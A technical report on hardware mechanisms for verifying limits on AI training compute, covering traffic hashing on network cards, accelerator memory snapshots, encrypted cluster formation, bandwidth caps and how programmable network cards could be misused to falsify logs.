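A serious violation may involve only a tiny fraction of the traffic. Suppose the operator of the 16 racks secretly sends 140 gigabytes of averaged gradients to a second cluster once an hour and describes them as something else. These transfers add up to 3.4 terabytes a day, or about 0.0013% of the 249-petabyte total. The verifier would need around 222,000 checks, covering 222 gigabytes, for a 95% chance of finding one of these blocks. Separately sampling the traffic between groups of machines that are supposed to be unrelated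 would work better.

### Hashing at full speed

Amodo Design tested hashing at 400 gigabits per second, half the rate in the examples above, because suitable parts were already on sale. A link at this speed can carry 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets per second, or about 5.5 million of the 9,000-byte packets common in AI data centres.

A simple checksum would be fast but easy to forge. The engineers changed the amount in a transfer message from 1,000 to 9,000 and got the same checksum by adjusting a few characters of padding. They also ruled out 64-bit hashes because, by their formula, two different packets would accidentally share a hash after about nine seconds at the highest packet rate, compared with about 1,200 years for a 128-bit hash. They then tested BLAKE3, an ordinary cryptographic hash, and versions of SipHash and AES-GMAC, which both require a secret key.

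The first tests hashed data already in the memory of a server with a 32-core AMD processor. The fastest 128-bit version of SipHash exceeded 400 gigabits per second at every packet size, while BLAKE3 did so only for inputs above about 4 kilobytes. On the 16 cores of a BlueField-3 DPU, no algorithm reached that speed.

The DPU also has an encryption circuit that can calculate AES-GMAC, but its speed levelled off at about 162 gigabits per second. The DPU's memory was the limit, because the circuit reads each packet from memory and writes it back with the hash, so the data crosses the memory connection twice. NVIDIA advertises 400 gigabits per second for a mode that avoids these crossings, but in that mode software receives only the pass or fail result of each packet's authenticity check, not the hash.

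The engineers then sent live traffic from a second server. The receiving program used DPDK, open-source software that takes packets from the network card without going through the operating system.

| Packet size | Which algorithms kept up with the incoming traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | None, although the sending server fell well short of 400 gigabits per second |
| 512 bytes | None, although a server with 64 cores might |
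| 1,500 bytes | SipHash and AES-GMAC, using most of the server |
| 4,096 bytes | AES-GMAC with 16 threads and SipHash with 32 |
| 9,000 bytes | All of them, including BLAKE3 |

With small packets, using more than 32 threads made the results worse because pairs of threads had to share a core, their queues overflowed, and the server dropped packets. In a real log, each dropped packet could make an honest operator fail a check.

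Traffic in a real cluster might be harder to handle. Amodo Design's engineers varied the source addresses of their test packets so that the network card would spread them evenly among the cores. In a ring all-reduce, each card receives from only one partner, so a few cores might get most of the work. Amodo Design had not yet established whether its test traffic resembled that of a frontier data centre. It also considers it an open question exactly which parts of the traffic to hash and how to define them so that someone else can reproduce the result.

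The choice of hash algorithm affects trust as well as speed. SipHash and AES-GMAC are secure only against someone who does not know the key. Cankaya's design requires the operator to recalculate the hashes, to check that the device is sending out nothing else. The operator needs the key to do this, but might then be able to forge the hashes. Of the algorithms tested, only BLAKE3 avoids this problem, and it was the slowest. Hashing larger blocks would speed it up, but the card would first have to sort the packets into blocks.

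Amodo Design concludes that a CPU can do the work, but that using a server for every link is unlikely to be acceptable in a scheme with more than 10,000 links. It does not consider the BlueField-3 viable and expects some schemes to need an FPGA or a custom chip, neither of which it has yet tested. The FETA project's *Results and deployment* reports a successful laboratory test of an FPGA that monitors traffic at this speed, 400 gigabits per second, though it tracks connections and does not hash their contents. The BlueField-4 has 64 cores, as many as Amodo Design thought a DPU might need, but it would have to handle 800 gigabits per second.

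A card that cannot hash every block could hash a random tenth of them. A secret transfer of 140 gigabytes would still leave about 14,000 hashes. The operator must not be able to predict which blocks the card will hash, because the operator could then send the incriminating data in the other blocks.

### Adding snapshots of the accelerator's memory

Traffic logs record what moves between machines. Shavit proposed recording what is in an accelerator's memory instead. At random moments, on average once every ten days in his example, the accelerator's firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy its share of the model's parameters to the operator's storage, and hash the copy. The moments are random because an operator that knew them in advance could swap in harmless parameters first.

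The firmware can store the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it can sign the hash, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and keep the chip frozen until the server confirms receipt.

Storing these snapshots takes far less space than storing the traffic. If a rack of 72 accelerators holds a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip's share is about 1.9 gigabytes. Saving one copy every ten days averages 0.19 gigabytes a day per chip, about a millionth of the traffic that each card sends in the earlier example.

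When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the operator has to produce the matching parameters and a "training transcript". The transcript contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved during training. The verifier reruns a few short stretches between saved copies and checks that the results are close to the originals, which allows for small hardware variations. The parameters can still match the hash exactly because the operator has kept the originals.

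Shavit uses the same sampling mathematics to calculate how many chips to inspect. Suppose a rule limits training to 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations, the amount used to train Google's PaLM, and an operator with 100,000 accelerators uses twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half of training are evidence of a violation, because the operator could have stopped at the limit. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the second half takes 30 days, that half must use at least 988 chips, or just under 1% of the total.

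A chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip has about a 0.94% chance of holding evidence, so inspecting 245 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding some. Inspectors would also look for signs of tampering, since the operator could have disabled the logging.

Snapshots would cover training that used only NVLink, which the traffic log misses. The log covers the days between snapshots and shows which machines worked together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a system taking such snapshots could also log network communication patterns to help auditors.

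The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme. Other researchers have forged transcripts that pass an early version of the rerun test, and Shavit left a reliable test as an open problem. He suggests making operators commit to their settings and data before training, when they cannot know what parameters a snapshot will record. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training. The firmware also has to find the parameters in memory and distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling.

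### What the log can establish

If the card works as designed, its log shows that certain bytes passed through it in a certain order, within a certain period, and that the operator has since produced the same bytes. It does not show what the bytes were for, because the hashes of gradients, a film and random noise all look alike. If the operator encrypts the data before it reaches the card, the log covers only the encrypted version, and the operator has to commit to the keys as well.

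Blocks also cut across files, so a random block may contain only the middle of one. Cankaya suggests that the operator supply a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which files or user requests. The manifest is an unverified claim by the operator, but the verifier can use it to request a complete file and check whether the manifest describes that file correctly.

The log does not show whether data also travelled by another route, such as NVLink, an unmonitored front-end card, or a disk carried out of the building. Comparing logs can help detect some of this traffic, since every block that one card sends should also appear in the receiving card's log. A block recorded at only one end may point to a machine missing from the verifier's list. To find a route with no monitoring at either end, the verifier has to inspect the cables and hardware.

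### How simple a logging card could be

A card that only keeps this kind of log needs a short list of functions, most of which Petrie and Aarne include in their own design:

| Function | Purpose | Demand at 800 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer on the data path | Holds data until the card has hashed it | A new megabyte every 10 microseconds |
| Hashing circuits | Calculate the hashes and the tree | 100 gigabytes per second |
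| Counter and memory for the last root | Reveal missing or reordered records | A few dozen bytes that survive a loss of power |
| Clock | Dates each root | One reading per second |
| Secret key and signing circuit | Show which card produced a root | One signature per second |
| Random number generator | Creates the key and the secret values in the hashes | Very little |
| Permanent storage | Keeps a copy of the roots | About 250 megabytes for 90 days, plus signatures |

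Only the buffer and the hashing circuits have to keep up with the traffic. A basic circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash, takes 64 steps to process 64 bytes. At a billion steps per second, it handles 1 gigabyte per second, so the card would need about 100 of these circuits working in parallel on different pieces of the data.

Fixed circuits could carry out every function in the table, but nobody could fix a design flaw in them with a software update. Petrie and Aarne ask for a programmable processor because they want the card to do more than keep a log, such as recheck some of the accelerator's calculations and accept new rules after installation.

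## Controlling which machines may exchange data

A network card that encrypts its traffic can prevent a forbidden exchange of data, while a log can only reveal one afterward. A machine without the right key cannot read the data it receives, so whoever controls the keys can decide which machines belong to a cluster and how large it may grow.

### Forming a cluster with keys

Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that combines two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a card's public key, but only that card can decrypt it, using its private key. This is too slow for gradients. Symmetric encryption, in which the sender and recipient share one secret key, is much faster. The cards therefore use public-key encryption only to hand out symmetric "session keys", and then encrypt the actual traffic with those. If the guarantee processor is on the network card,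 the protocol works as follows:

1. The operator declares which cards may send data to which others, giving each card's unique identifier. This is the network graph.
2. Each card finds its own recipients in the graph.
3. Each card gets its recipients' public keys, either from an outside authority that has to approve the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. Each card generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
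5. Each card encrypts its session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to that recipient.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys, and can also check that the senders have approval.
7. The recipients load the session keys into the circuits that decrypt their incoming data.

Suppose the operator of the 16 racks in the earlier example declares a ring of 1,152 cards. Each card has one recipient, so it looks up one public key and sends its session key once. If the operator then plugs in an undeclared seventeenth rack, no card sends that rack a session key. Its accelerators cannot read the gradients, and the other cards have no key for accepting anything it sends.

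The keys do not restrict traffic over NVLink or through unmonitored front-end cards. The operator can also connect machines with ordinary network cards into a separate cluster without anyone's approval, so the verifier still needs a reliable list of the operator's accelerators.

### Central approval or a local table

With central approval, an operator has to report a cluster's layout before the cluster can start work. The authority receives the requests from all the cards, so it can assemble the whole graph. It can refuse approval or grant it with conditions, such as a maximum bandwidth or an end date.

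With a local table, nobody outside has to know that the cluster exists. This suits an operator that wants to keep its network layout secret or has no outside connection at the site. The table shows only that a recipient is a genuine monitored card, so a card could keep accepting genuine recipients indefinitely unless its firmware also capped how many it may accept.

Whoever maintains the table could add the public key of an ordinary computer, and the cards would then treat that computer as another card. The manufacturer would usually supply the table, as NVIDIA already does for customers who check attestations offline. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the cards' manufacture publish its own table, so that anyone can compare the tables.

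The number of public-key encryptions depends on the graph. In the ring, 1,152 cards perform 1,152 encryptions in step 5. If every card may send to every other, they perform about 1.3 million. Under the same rule, 100,000 cards would perform about ten billion. Petrie and Aarne note that a central service could reduce this work.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the traffic itself with AES-GCM, a standard form of symmetric encryption. The sender encrypts a running counter with its session key to produce a stream of random-looking bits, then combines this stream with the data. It can prepare the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds very little delay. AES-GCM also calculates a short tag that lets the recipient check whether anyone has changed the data on the way.

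Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 that does all the encryption itself. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. They add half as much again for the tag, making 75. At the H100's speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, encrypting all its NVLink traffic would take

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of its computing power. The equivalent for PCIe, the connection through which the accelerator reaches the network card, is

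(128 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%.

The printed formula for PCIe uses 3,000 gigabytes per second, the speed of the H100's memory, which would give 11%. But the stated result is 0.5%, which matches the 128 gigabytes per second given for PCIe elsewhere, so the formula probably contains a copying error.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it. If lost computing power counts as cost, encrypting PCIe traffic stays within both limits, while encrypting NVLink traffic stays within only the 5% limit.

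Dedicated circuits would spare the accelerator this work, which is substantial. A Vera Rubin tray needs about 7 terabits per second of network bandwidth, according to the hardware news site ServeTheHome, and at 75 operations per byte this requires about 66 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 can encrypt 800 gigabits per second, the full speed of its connection.

Where suitable circuits are missing, the devices could check the origin of a random sample of the traffic instead. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure. It could reveal data from an unapproved machine, but it would not stop such a machine from reading what the others send.

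### One key per sender

AI training often involves sending the same data to many machines. If a card uses one session key for all its recipients, it can encrypt the data once and send all of them the same encrypted copy. With a separate key for each pair of cards, it would have to encrypt the data again for every recipient.

A single key per sender also helps with a weakness of AES-GCM. The starting value of the counter, called a nonce, must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can reveal information about the data and let an attacker forge tags. Only one card encrypts with each session key, so that card can avoid repeats by counting.

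The drawback is that an attacker who compromises one card gets the session key of every card that sends to it. With those keys, the attacker could read everything these senders transmit, including data meant for other cards, and forge messages in their names, because the key that checks a tag can also produce one. In the ring, the attacker would get only one other card's key, compared with 1,151 if all 1,152 cards may send to each other.

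Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their earlier hashes with their private keys, which the compromised card does not have. Recipients could then detect a forgery, but only after accepting it, and the signatures would not stop the attacker from reading.

Many networks reduce traffic by having switches add up the gradients in transit, but a switch must decrypt the gradients to do this. It needs the session keys of all the cards whose data it combines, and has to encrypt the total again before sending it on. Each such switch therefore has to join the trusted set, with its own identity and guarantee processor. A compromised switch that serves 64 cards would expose the traffic of all 64 and could falsify the sums. An operator could avoid having to trust the switches by leaving the addition to the accelerators, but would lose the saving in traffic.

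### Fixed sets, caps and bandwidth limits

Some simpler limits do not need a new graph for every cluster. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", a group of accelerators that the manufacturer authorises to communicate quickly with each other and only very slowly with anything else. The devices check themselves for changed firmware or added chips and stop working if they find any.

An "adjustable cap" is more flexible. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other accelerator before exchanging data with it, and accepts only a limited number of partners. A regulator can later authorise a higher or lower number. If the regulator lowers the cap, the accelerators cut the excess connections.

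However, counting each card's partners is a poor way to limit the size of a cluster, because a card in a ring all-reduce has only two partners no matter how many racks join. A cap would have to apply to the whole connected group, so someone would again need to see the whole graph of connections.

A bandwidth limit between groups of accelerators can be enforced without identifying which machines are connected to each other. The network card only has to count bytes and hold back packets once the count is too high. It needs no keys and doesn't have to read encrypted data. This approach assumes that machines answering users' requests exchange very little data with other groups, while a large training run needs fast links between groups.

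Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They first estimated how much bandwidth training and answering requests each need, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes at 2 bytes each. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much in a 10-second training step, it needs about 134 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 accelerators that answers requests at 10,000 tokens per second each, with 2 bytes per token, needs only 1.4 megabytes per second. By this estimate, training needs nearly 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

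Their experiment used two servers, each with two A100 accelerators, and an Ethernet link of 100 gigabits per second:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, models of 8 and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
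| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which separates the two kinds of work in this test. Image generation came close to the limit at only one image every two seconds, so a busier image service would need a higher one. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit. At 1 megabyte per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter would take 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending models through a server that the verifier trusts.

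The prototype was software on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially easy to deceive. Its alarm also checked the speed only every 15 seconds, so an operator could send bursts of data between readings until the hourly total revealed them. A hard limit built into a network card would prevent such bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has already built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit each tray's bandwidth.

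### Training that communicates less

The low-communication run in the table used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps before the servers combine their changes. In this run, they combined them every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the bursts of traffic easily.

A hard limit gives the verifier a less favorable result. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run would take about 1.4 hours to send its 10 terabytes. Under a limit of 1 megabyte per second, it would take 116 days, about 2,000 times as long. But the low-communication DiLoCo run could send its 100 gigabytes in 28 hours under the same limit. An operator who switched to DiLoCo would therefore need only about 20 times as long as the unrestricted ordinary run, which is below the 100-fold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider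 prohibitive.

Larger models are harder to hide. In the example with 16 racks and 70 billion parameters, each replica sends 262.5 gigabytes per exchange, and 500 steps take 12.5 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second for each rack, one exchange would take three days. To avoid delay, the operator would have to cut its traffic by a further factor of 350, for example by combining changes less often, sending them in fewer bits, or sending only some of them. These measures can make training less effective, but researchers keep improving them because companies also want to train across distant data centres.

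The verifier could respond by lowering the limit, but it must leave enough bandwidth for legitimate inference, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate at 1.4 megabytes per second for a busy rack. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters and so exchanges much less data. Either might already fit under the limit. The limit does not affect training that stays inside one rack.

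O'Gara and colleagues expect improvements in decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licences for individual chips. A licence still applies to a chip that exchanges hardly any data.

### Amazon's cards and the question of whom they serve

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has used the Nitro System as a security boundary since 2017. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server whose main board runs the customer's programs, while all data entering or leaving passes through separate cards with their own processors and firmware. The newer network cards encrypt traffic between customers' virtual machines, and AWS says this doesn't slow the traffic down. The unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' protected memory, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's software can read them.

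The cards can also keep a server from running. The main Nitro card holds the server's processors in reset until it has checked their firmware. If the card finds changes in its own start-up code, the server goes out of service. Encrypting data on the card and blocking servers that fail a check are therefore ordinary practice in a very large cloud, though the performance figures come from Amazon.

AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components in operation never initiate outside communication and only answer commands. A card that needs central approval would instead have to request it, and if the card contacted a foreign authority directly, the operator would have another channel to worry about. The operator could reduce the danger by inspecting the requests and signed answers and then carrying them itself.

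Nitro has to protect customers' data even from Amazon's own staff, because AWS regards protecting customers from the cloud's operator as the main purpose of confidential computing. As evidence that it does, AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group, its published design documents, and service terms that restrict its operators' access.

This may be enough for a customer, even though Amazon controls the cards, their updates and the buildings. Amazon would lose business if the cards failed, and a customer who feels cheated can leave or sue. When the two parties are rival states, the one that owns the building may want the card to fail. It also has good reason to reject a card whose updates the other side can sign alone, and there may be no court that both would obey.

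### Encrypted computing across many accelerators in 2026

Until recently, encryption on the accelerators covered only part of a cluster. The H100 has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but they were meant for confidential work on a single accelerator. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that NVIDIA's early release of confidential computing did not yet work across several servers.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack goes much further. NVIDIA says it encrypts the NVLink traffic among its 72 accelerators and their connections to CPUs and other devices, so that the whole rack forms one protected area. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this for a whole rack. In January 2026, CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's partners would begin selling the racks in the second half of the year. NVIDIA claims confidential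 work runs at nearly normal speed.

The ConnectX-9 cards can encrypt traffic between racks. NVIDIA's attestation service covers these cards, the CPUs, accelerators, firmware, drivers and running workload, and customers can use it at a site with no outside connection.

NVIDIA's product already includes much of the technology needed for encrypted clusters. But it was built to protect a model's owner from thieves and from the cloud provider, and NVIDIA does not describe any way to make the release of keys depend on an agreed limit. Within a rack, the accelerators and their switches would have to enforce any such limit, rather than the network cards. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values that the attestation service uses to check each device, and a state that distrusts American companies may not accept this.

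### Blocking compared with recording

If a card that controls access fails, it may hold up every accelerator in the training run, whereas a card that only keeps records can fail without stopping anyone's work. If each card wrongly refused a connection once in ten years, a cluster of 1,152 cards would have a false refusal about every three days, and a cluster of 16,000 about every five and a half hours.

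Repairs cause trouble more regularly. Technicians can replace a tray in a Vera Rubin rack while the rest of the rack keeps working, but the new tray's cards have new identifiers, so somebody has to approve the cards before the training run can use them. The other cards can exclude the old tray by generating new session keys and not sending them to it. This works even if a dishonest operator keeps the old tray running elsewhere.

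A fixed set has no such step, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to change its members securely. The authority could approve spare machines in advance, but an operator with 5% more approved machines than it needs could use them to build a 5% larger cluster.

Whoever can refuse a replacement can also stop the cluster. Other proposals would give a regulator more direct control. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a firmware update that disables an AI chip unless it has a current licence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) would let the manufacturer or a regulator renew such licences, and says they would be useful when an owner obtained a chip illegally or refuses a required check.

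Withholding keys from network cards is milder. It would stop large training runs, but each rack could keep answering users' requests as long as its front-end connection worked. Even so, few governments would want a rival to be able to withhold keys during a crisis.

Petrie and Aarne would divide control of firmware updates by requiring a minimum number of named parties to sign each one. The same rule could apply to approving clusters. If three of five parties had to sign, no single state could block a rival's cluster, but any three parties together could.

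The parties would also have to agree on how long an approval lasts. If approvals expired daily, the authority could stop a forbidden run within a day, but if the authority's computers failed for more than a day, every cluster that depended on them would stop. With 90-day approvals, clusters could keep running through such a failure, but an operator would have time to finish a 30-day training run after the authority had decided to stop it.

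## How much computation a network card can carry out

A network card must be able to compute in order to hash traffic, distribute keys or count bytes, and that ability may also let it do things its designers never intended. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card partly because it is typically simpler than a CPU. How much a verifier can rely on that simplicity depends on which processors the card contains and who is allowed to give them instructions.

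### What current cards contain

NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card handles 800 gigabits per second. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025), a presentation at the chip design conference Hot Chips, describes two kinds of programmable processor on the card, alongside its fixed circuits. One processes packets, handling encryption, routing and the separation of different customers' traffic. The other has 16 cores and runs the algorithms that decide how fast to send data and by which path. The chip also contains an Ethernet switch and a PCIe switch, which connects accelerators, CPUs and storage inside the server.

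The datasheet for the next model, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC*, does not give the number of processors. It lists programmable RDMA transport as well as programmable congestion control, so software can also change how the card delivers data.

A BlueField-4 is closer to a complete server. The table combines Burstein's figures with those in NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet. The clock speed comes from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

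| Part | ConnectX-8 | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose CPU | None listed | 64 Arm cores at 1.7 GHz |
| Processor for network events | 16 RISC-V cores | 16 cores running 256 threads |
| Main memory | Size not given | Up to 128 GB |
| Built-in storage | None listed | Up to 512 GB |
| Software the customer can add | Congestion control, routing, RDMA transport | The same, plus packaged applications |

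*OptiNIC* (2025), which proposes a simpler RDMA card, describes the ConnectX family differently, as having no programmability in the data path. Its designers wanted a card that would accept packets in any order and tolerate losses. On existing cards, they had to work around the built-in rules by sending every packet as a separate write. A card may thus contain many processors that customers can't program. Those processors still matter to a verifier because they run code that somebody wrote.

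Even BlueField-4's 64 cores could not easily inspect all the traffic passing through the card, because memory speed would limit them, as it limited the BlueField-3's encryption circuit in Amodo Design's tests. ServeTheHome lists BlueField-4's memory speed as 275 gigabytes per second. With the network running at full rate, writing the traffic in one direction to memory and reading it back for hashing would take 200 gigabytes per second, and doing so in both directions would take 400. Hashing all the traffic would therefore need dedicated circuits on the data path, unless most of the data stayed in the processor's small internal caches.

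### An open card that anyone can reprogram

*SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) describes a research network card that shows where programmable cards are heading. The card uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured, and its design is public. It runs at 200 gigabits per second and looks like an ordinary network card to the server's operating system. Users can add up to 16 of their own processing units, which can access all the network traffic and the memory of CPUs, accelerators and solid-state drives.

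Ramhorst and colleagues put these units directly on the data path because a packet leaves so little time for processing. At 200 gigabits per second, a packet of 4,178 bytes takes

(4,178 × 8) / (200 × 10⁹) ≈ 167 nanoseconds.

Ramhorst and colleagues' circuits run at 391 megahertz, which gives them about 65 clock cycles for each packet. At 800 gigabits per second, the same circuits would have only 16. The researchers argue that embedded CPUs are therefore too slow to process every packet, and that the programmable congestion control on BlueField-3 cannot react to every packet at full speed. A circuit can keep up because it handles each packet in a fixed number of cycles.

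One of SCENIC's examples resembles a monitor. A circuit on the data path tracks connections at full speed and classifies them by where in the data centre they come from. Ordinary Arm cores on the same chip regularly read the totals and set a traffic limit, which the circuit enforces. The basic SCENIC design uses 11.5% of the logic on the newest chip tested, which leaves plenty of room for such additions.

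SCENIC's open design would make it easier to audit than a commercial card, but its flexibility could also let an operator remove the monitoring. Swapping one congestion-control circuit for another took 8 milliseconds on average, and a second circuit, loaded in advance, could take over without interrupting traffic. If an operator could replace a logging circuit as easily, six seconds without it would be enough to send 140 gigabytes of averaged gradients unrecorded. A monitor on such a card would have to record every change of circuit somewhere that the new circuit could not alter.

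### Building programs out of RDMA operations

A network card without programmable processors might still be programmable. *RDMA is Turing complete, we just did not know it yet!* (Reda, Canini and colleagues, 2021) describes working programs built from a card's ordinary operations for moving data. A system is Turing complete if it could carry out any computation, given enough memory and time.

To use RDMA, software writes instructions, called work requests, into a queue in the server's memory and tells the card to start. Each request contains a code for the operation, such as "read" or "write", and the addresses of the data. The standard operations don't include conditional branches or loops.

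According to Reda and colleagues, a Turing-complete system must be able to read and write any amount of memory, choose between actions depending on a condition, and repeat actions. RDMA already reads and writes memory. It can do the other two because the queue of requests is itself in memory, so one request can edit a later one before the card carries it out.

The editing relies on compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value in memory only if it currently equals an expected value. Suppose a program should return 1 if two numbers, *x* and *y*, are equal, and 0 if they are not:

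1. The program places a "do nothing" request in the queue and stores *x* in a field of this request that doesn't affect what the card does.
2. An earlier request uses compare-and-swap to check whether those parts of the request contain "do nothing" and *y*.
3. If they do, *x* equals *y*, and the swap turns "do nothing" into "write".
4. The card reaches the edited request and writes 1 as the answer. If the numbers differ, it does nothing and the answer stays 0.

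The timing needs care because cards usually fetch several requests in advance, and editing a request has no effect once the card has fetched it. Reda and colleagues therefore used a queue mode in which the card does not fetch ahead. They added two operations: WAIT, which holds the card until an earlier request has finished, and ENABLE, which lets it fetch the next one.

The same operations make loops possible. The queue is circular and the card does not erase old requests, so a WAIT and an ENABLE at the end can make the card run the requests again without help from the CPU. The card's counters keep rising, so the program also has to increase the counters inside its WAIT and ENABLE requests on each round. An "if" takes at least five operations, and each round of this kind of loop takes at least nine.

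The proof that this is enough for any computation is a sketch. It builds on Stephen Dolan's earlier result that "mov", an instruction of ordinary PC processors that copies data, is Turing complete on its own. Reda and colleagues explain how RDMA operations can imitate the necessary forms of "mov".

### What the RDMA programs achieved

Reda and colleagues ran their programs on ConnectX-5 cards in three directly connected servers. They first had to change configuration registers in the cards' firmware so that programs could use the spare field freely. They expected the method to work on ConnectX-3 and later cards that support WAIT and ENABLE. Intel's cards had no equivalent of WAIT.

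The main test used Memcached, a program that stores values and looks them up by name. Normally, either the server's CPU performs the lookup or the client does it with two RDMA reads, one to find the value and one to fetch it. Reda and colleagues had the server's network card find and return the value by itself. This cut the average delay by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with the CPU and up to 1.7 compared with the two RDMA reads.

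A separate test measured lookups while other clients kept the server's CPU busy. With 16 such clients, the 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1% of lookups exceed, was 35 times as long on the CPU as on the card. Lookups on the card stayed below 7 microseconds because they did not have to wait for the CPU.

A network card can also keep answering requests after software on its server crashes, which matters more for monitoring. When Reda and colleagues killed Memcached, the ordinary version took at least a second to restart and another 1.25 seconds to rebuild its tables, while the card kept answering requests. They had an otherwise empty program hold the card's queues so that the operating system would not delete them. The card also kept working after they deliberately crashed the operating system. A verifier therefore cannot assume that a server has stopped exchanging data just because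 its CPU has stopped.

### Whether current cards keep the necessary features

Current ConnectX cards still have some form of WAIT. DPDK's *doc/nics/mlx5*, a documentation update from March 2026, explains how software uses it to send packets at set times. On a ConnectX-6 Dx, the driver needs two extra queues to keep time, and these rely on the same family of features as Reda and colleagues' method. From ConnectX-7 onward, software can put the delay directly into the request and doesn't need the extra queues.

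This does not show that the RDMA programs would run on a ConnectX-9, because they also need ENABLE, a queue that other requests can edit, and firmware settings that leave the spare field free. Someone would have to test them on the newer card, and a later firmware version could change the result.

The result might not matter much for the newest cards, since ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 openly offer programmable functions. Research is moving in the same direction. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) mentions a proposal called RDX, which would extend RDMA from reading and writing another machine's memory to running code on that machine. The result is still a warning to anyone designing a simple card, because operations meant only to move data can sometimes be combined into programs.

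### Too slow to train a model, fast enough to falsify a log

An operator could not hide a large training run on its network cards. The fastest card that Reda and colleagues measured, a ConnectX-6, performed 112 million RDMA operations per second. An H100 GPU can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about 18 million times as many.

The gap is even wider for useful programs. A ConnectX-5 runs the self-repeating loop about 300,000 times per second. If each round did one arithmetic operation, the card would need 209 years to do as much arithmetic as an H100 does in one second.

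DPUs are far more powerful but still no substitute for accelerators. If each of BlueField-4's 64 cores performed 100 operations per clock cycle, the card would reach about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 0.5% of an H100's speed. The 16 Vera Rubin racks in the earlier example would have 288 of these DPUs, one for every four accelerators. Together, the DPUs would add about 0.1% to the accelerators' computing power, even at the modest accelerator speed assumed in that example.

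Falsifying a log takes much less computation. A ConnectX-5 can evaluate about 700,000 "if" statements per second. A card running at 800 gigabits per second produces 100,000 one-megabyte blocks in that time, so this rate allows about seven decisions per block. If a hidden program could reach the memory that holds the hashes, it could check whether a block was going to a certain machine and, if so, replace the block's hash. The danger is that the card does something the verifier did not predict, which may take only a few instructions.

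### Why "Turing complete" does not mean "impossible to verify"

Mathematicians have proved that nobody can decide what arbitrary programs will do, but this does not show that a Turing-complete card can never be trustworthy.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

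No checker can always tell whether a program would ever send out a card's secret key. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P, blocks anything P tries to send, and then sends the key. The new program sends the key only if P eventually stops, so a checker that always worked could tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

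The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is correct. For example, a logging program might run an endless loop that takes a block, hashes it, and adds the hash to the tree. An engineer can prove that this loop never sends the key by showing that no instruction in it reads the key. The proof holds even though the card can run other programs, as long as nobody can replace or alter this one.

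A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by accepting only programs that it can show to be safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it never has to accept a dangerous one.

Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem when discussing the operator's AI workloads, where it is more relevant because the operator can write any program it likes. The theorem could limit a verifier's ability to predict from the code alone whether a workload would break a rule, though they consider it unclear how much this matters for typical AI workloads. They suggest recording operations as they happen, so that the verifier only has to judge what the program did, not everything it might have done. They estimate that this would produce roughly 10 kilobytes of records per accelerator per second.

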